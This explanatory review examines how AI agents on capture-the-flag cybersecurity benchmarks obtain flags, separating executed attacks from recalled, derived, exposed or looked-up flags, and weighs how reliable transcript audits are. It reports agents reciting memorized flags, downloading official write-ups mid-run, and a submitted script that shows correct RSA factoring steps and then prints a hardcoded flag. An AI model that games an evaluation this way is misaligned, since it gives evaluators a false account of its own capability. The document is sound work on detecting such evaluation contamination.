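A language model then labels each step with a technique and a phase of the attack, such as gathering information or exploitation. From the labeled sequence, the tool picks out three events:

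- the exploitation act, which is the first step that really attacks the target
- the flag's first appearance, and whether it came from the target, an outside source or the model's reasoning
- the submission of the flag.

Fixed rules are enough to find the flag's first appearance and its submission. Finding the exploitation act takes judgment, and the tool has no reference solutions to compare the steps with.

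A flag that comes from the target counts as a genuine solve if the model performed an act of exploitation before getting it, and as an "undemonstrated exploit" otherwise. When a flag appears only in the model's reasoning, human reviewers decide whether the model recalled it, derived it, guessed it or got it from something else in the run.

### How often the agents recalled a flag

Milner and colleagues excluded 47 attempts they couldn't evaluate. In the other 1,388, the agents recovered 1,056 flags. The table combines the published percentages and counts.

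| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Found it exposed, with no attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Derived it in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled it | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked it up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The human reviewers labeled the 127 flags that first appeared in reasoning: 115 as derived, 9 as recalled, 1 as leaked, 1 as guessed and 1 as unclear. These 127 are part of the 1,056 recovered flags. Milner and colleagues report that 10.9% of flags were derived, which matches 115 out of 1,056, and the categories add up to the full total. The recall rate is therefore 9 in 1,056, or about 0.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.6% if we treat the recoveries as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because all six models attempted the same challenges.

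Milner and colleagues instead emphasize that they could verify an attack for only 62% to 87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. The lack of a verified attack does not show that a model had memorized the flag. Of the 286 flags without an executed attack, the agents found about half in the open, derived 40%, and recalled only 3%.

Counting only executed attacks would lower the overall solve rate from 76.1% to 55.5%. Removing only the nine recalled flags would lower it to 75.4%.

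Cybench had the lowest share of verified attacks. On Robust CBC, one of the benchmark's hardest challenges for people, all six models recovered the flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was directly exposed. A tester who saw only the scores might have wrongly attributed the result to skill in advanced cryptography or to a memorized write-up.

Finding an exposed flag can be hard to distinguish from solving the challenge. An agent that searches a program for readable text may be using the intended solution to an easy challenge, or it may have found a flag that the organizers meant to hide better. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even human reviewers can't always tell which happened on trivial challenges. This uncertainty affects the number of verified attacks much more than the number of recalled flags.

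### A flag recalled without the program

DeepSeek V4 Pro showed what recall looks like in a transcript when it called an InterCode challenge "well-known" and stated its flag. The challenge, msc_7, has a program called warm that reveals the flag through its help option. The agent tried several times to download the program, but the machine couldn't find the server. It then searched the local files and found only empty ones, so it gave the flag without ever running the program.

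This is strong evidence of recall because the agent had nothing to calculate the flag from. The agent is unlikely to have guessed it, since CAISI found no successful guesses in its Cybench logs and the reviewers in this study found only one.

The remark that the challenge is well known would be much weaker evidence on its own. Kouremetis and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages analyzing sop, a reverse engineering challenge from GlacierCTF 2023, and then remarked that this was a known challenge. The model knew which competition the challenge came from, but it got the flag by searching online, downloading the official write-ups and reading the solving script.

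DeepSeek stated the flag only after it had failed to solve the challenge the normal way. A tester could create this situation by disconnecting the target and removing any files that would make the challenge solvable. Any correct flag would then have to come from memory or a guess, as in a recall probe, but the agent would have its usual prompt and software.

### Audits that report no recall

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system that rewrites an agent's instructions and notes after each failed attempt at a target. They checked its successful runs on NYU CTF Bench and AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, for two signs of recall: flags submitted before any meaningful interaction with the target, and flags that nothing in the earlier output supported.

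They say that successful agents generally inspected the target, ran tools and revised their approach before submitting a flag. But they give no counts, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The second check would have caught the DeepSeek case, but checking only for early submissions would have missed it because that agent had already tried several downloads and searches.

Fan and colleagues also point out that even single-pass runs of ACE, a rival method in their comparison, typically used hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than reciting a flag would take. This is weak evidence against recall, because the published averages consist mostly of failed runs. ACE solved at most 34.4% of the NYU challenges in this setting. A few runs in which the agent recited the flag immediately would barely change the average.

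CyberEvolver's main result is less vulnerable to recall than an ordinary score. CyberEvolver solved an average of 13.6 percentage points more tasks than the same models did in 16 independent attempts with the original agent. A model that had memorized a flag could use it in both conditions, so recall could raise both scores without explaining much of the difference.

Some audits check only whether agents looked up answers during a run. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, reports that agents consulted published security advisories in 4 of 124 successful runs. Ten of the runs had no surviving transcript, so the true number may be higher. The paper states that the audit doesn't rule out memorization from training.

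### Scripts that print a fixed flag

A transcript can also contain a convincing attack that has no connection to the submitted flag. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a student competition at CSAW, where teams use language models to solve challenges and submit their transcripts as evidence.

In the challenge obligatory-rsa, two RSA keys share a prime factor. RSA relies on large numbers being hard to factor, but a factor shared by two numbers is easy to find. In an example with small numbers, the keys might be 3,233 and 3,599. Their greatest common divisor is 61, so they factor into 61 × 53 and 61 × 59. A solver can use these factors to calculate the private keys and decrypt the message.

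The script in one submission found the shared factor, factored both keys and confirmed that the private keys were correct. It then printed a hardcoded flag instead of decrypting the message. A reader who saw only the output would have seen a correct flag after a series of correct steps.

Judges can test such a script by encrypting a different message with the same keys and running the script on the result. This script would still print the old flag instead of the new message because it doesn't really decrypt its input.

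The fixed flag doesn't prove that a model had memorized it. Xi and colleagues say the judges couldn't determine whether it came from the documented work or from an outside source such as a write-up. The organizers had also supplied the correct flags with the challenges to let teams check their answers, and a student or a model could have copied the flag from there. Xi and colleagues found eight invalid submissions in 2024 and 2025, but some involved people giving hints to agents that were supposed to work alone, and the paper doesn't say how many contained fixed flags.

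### How reliable the labels are

CTF-Abacus uses two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, to label the steps. To check the results, security researchers judged 92 attempts again without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of a genuine solve (consistent with 72 of 77) and 86.7% of its verdicts of an undemonstrated exploit (consistent with 13 of 15). Because the second group has only 15 cases, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

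A sample of this size could easily miss a few recalled flags that the tool had misclassified. If nine of the 921 flags that the tool traced to the target were actually recalled, the number of recalled flags would double, but a random sample of 92 would contain none of the nine about 39% of the time. CAISI's transcript tool has a similar weakness. People confirmed each successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cases that the tool missed.

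Reviewers can also mistake a recalled flag for a derived one, because a model that remembers the answer may still write out a plausible calculation. An error in the calculation can reveal this. In Dynastic's cipher, FMCJ decrypts to FLAG, and the second letter moves back one place from M to L. If a model writes that M becomes K but still answers FLAG, the answer probably didn't come from its calculation.

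If the models had recalled 10% of the 115 derived flags, the number of recalled flags would rise from 9 to about 20. Even if they had recalled all 115, recalled flags would make up about 12% of recoveries.

Milner and colleagues also tested whether a simpler program could replace the full analysis. The program found the command that first produced the flag and classified that command by keywords. It raised an alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported recoveries, but also for 28.2% of those with an executed attack. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsupported recoveries found, was 0.28 out of a possible 1. Raising the same number of alarms at random would also score about 0.28, if derived flags count as unsupported.

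That test measured how well keywords separate executed attacks from other recoveries, not how well they detect recall. A program can easily find the flags that first appear in reasoning, but only 9 of those 127 flags (7%) were recalled. Someone still has to read the reasoning to tell recalled flags from derived ones.

### Remembered steps look like a real solve

A transcript reveals much less when a model remembers the solution but not the flag. An agent that remembers how to solve Dynastic might print the two files, write a loop that subtracts each letter's position, and run it. The flag would appear in the output after a real decryption, so CTF-Abacus would count this as a genuine solve. An agent that worked out the method from source.py could leave the same transcript.

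The model's written reasoning may not help either. In Li and colleagues' forecasting experiment, models benefited from knowledge of later events but rarely mentioned those events in their reasoning. Fan and colleagues, discussing a benchmark of known web vulnerabilities, concede that evidence that a model really worked on a target can't rule out that it had already seen write-ups.

A reader can detect some remembered solutions by tracing arbitrary values, such as function addresses, the same way they trace the flag. If an agent uses the right address before it has examined the program, it probably remembered the address.

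### Why agents recall fewer flags than models asked directly

When Benkraouda and colleagues asked Opus 4.7 for picoCTF flags, it recited 7.4% of them, almost nine times the recall rate in the CTF-Abacus runs. Part of the difference may come from the choice of challenges, since only one of the four sets in CTF-Abacus, InterCode, comes from picoCTF. If all nine recalled flags were from InterCode and the agents attempted all 100 of its tasks, the recall rate on that set would be about 1.9%. The 7.4% represents only two flags, so its margin of error includes 1.9%. The two tests also used different models.

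But we would expect a gap even with the same models and challenges, because an agent with working files and tools often doesn't need to recite the flag. Suppose a model can recite the flags for seven challenges and can solve six of them from their files. If it uses its memory only when it can't find a solution, the transcripts will show one recalled flag, while a recall probe could find all seven. In the other six runs, the flag will first appear in a tool's output, and the transcript may not show that the model already knew it.

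In a recall probe, the model is also asked for the flag immediately, while an agent is normally told to investigate the challenge. The agent may therefore find the flag with its tools before it has any reason to state it from memory.

Benkraouda and colleagues could test this explanation on their own data, because they ran agents on the same challenges. They could check whether Opus 4.7 solved the two challenges whose flags it had recited. For any it solved, they could check whether the flag appeared in its reasoning before it appeared in a command's output.
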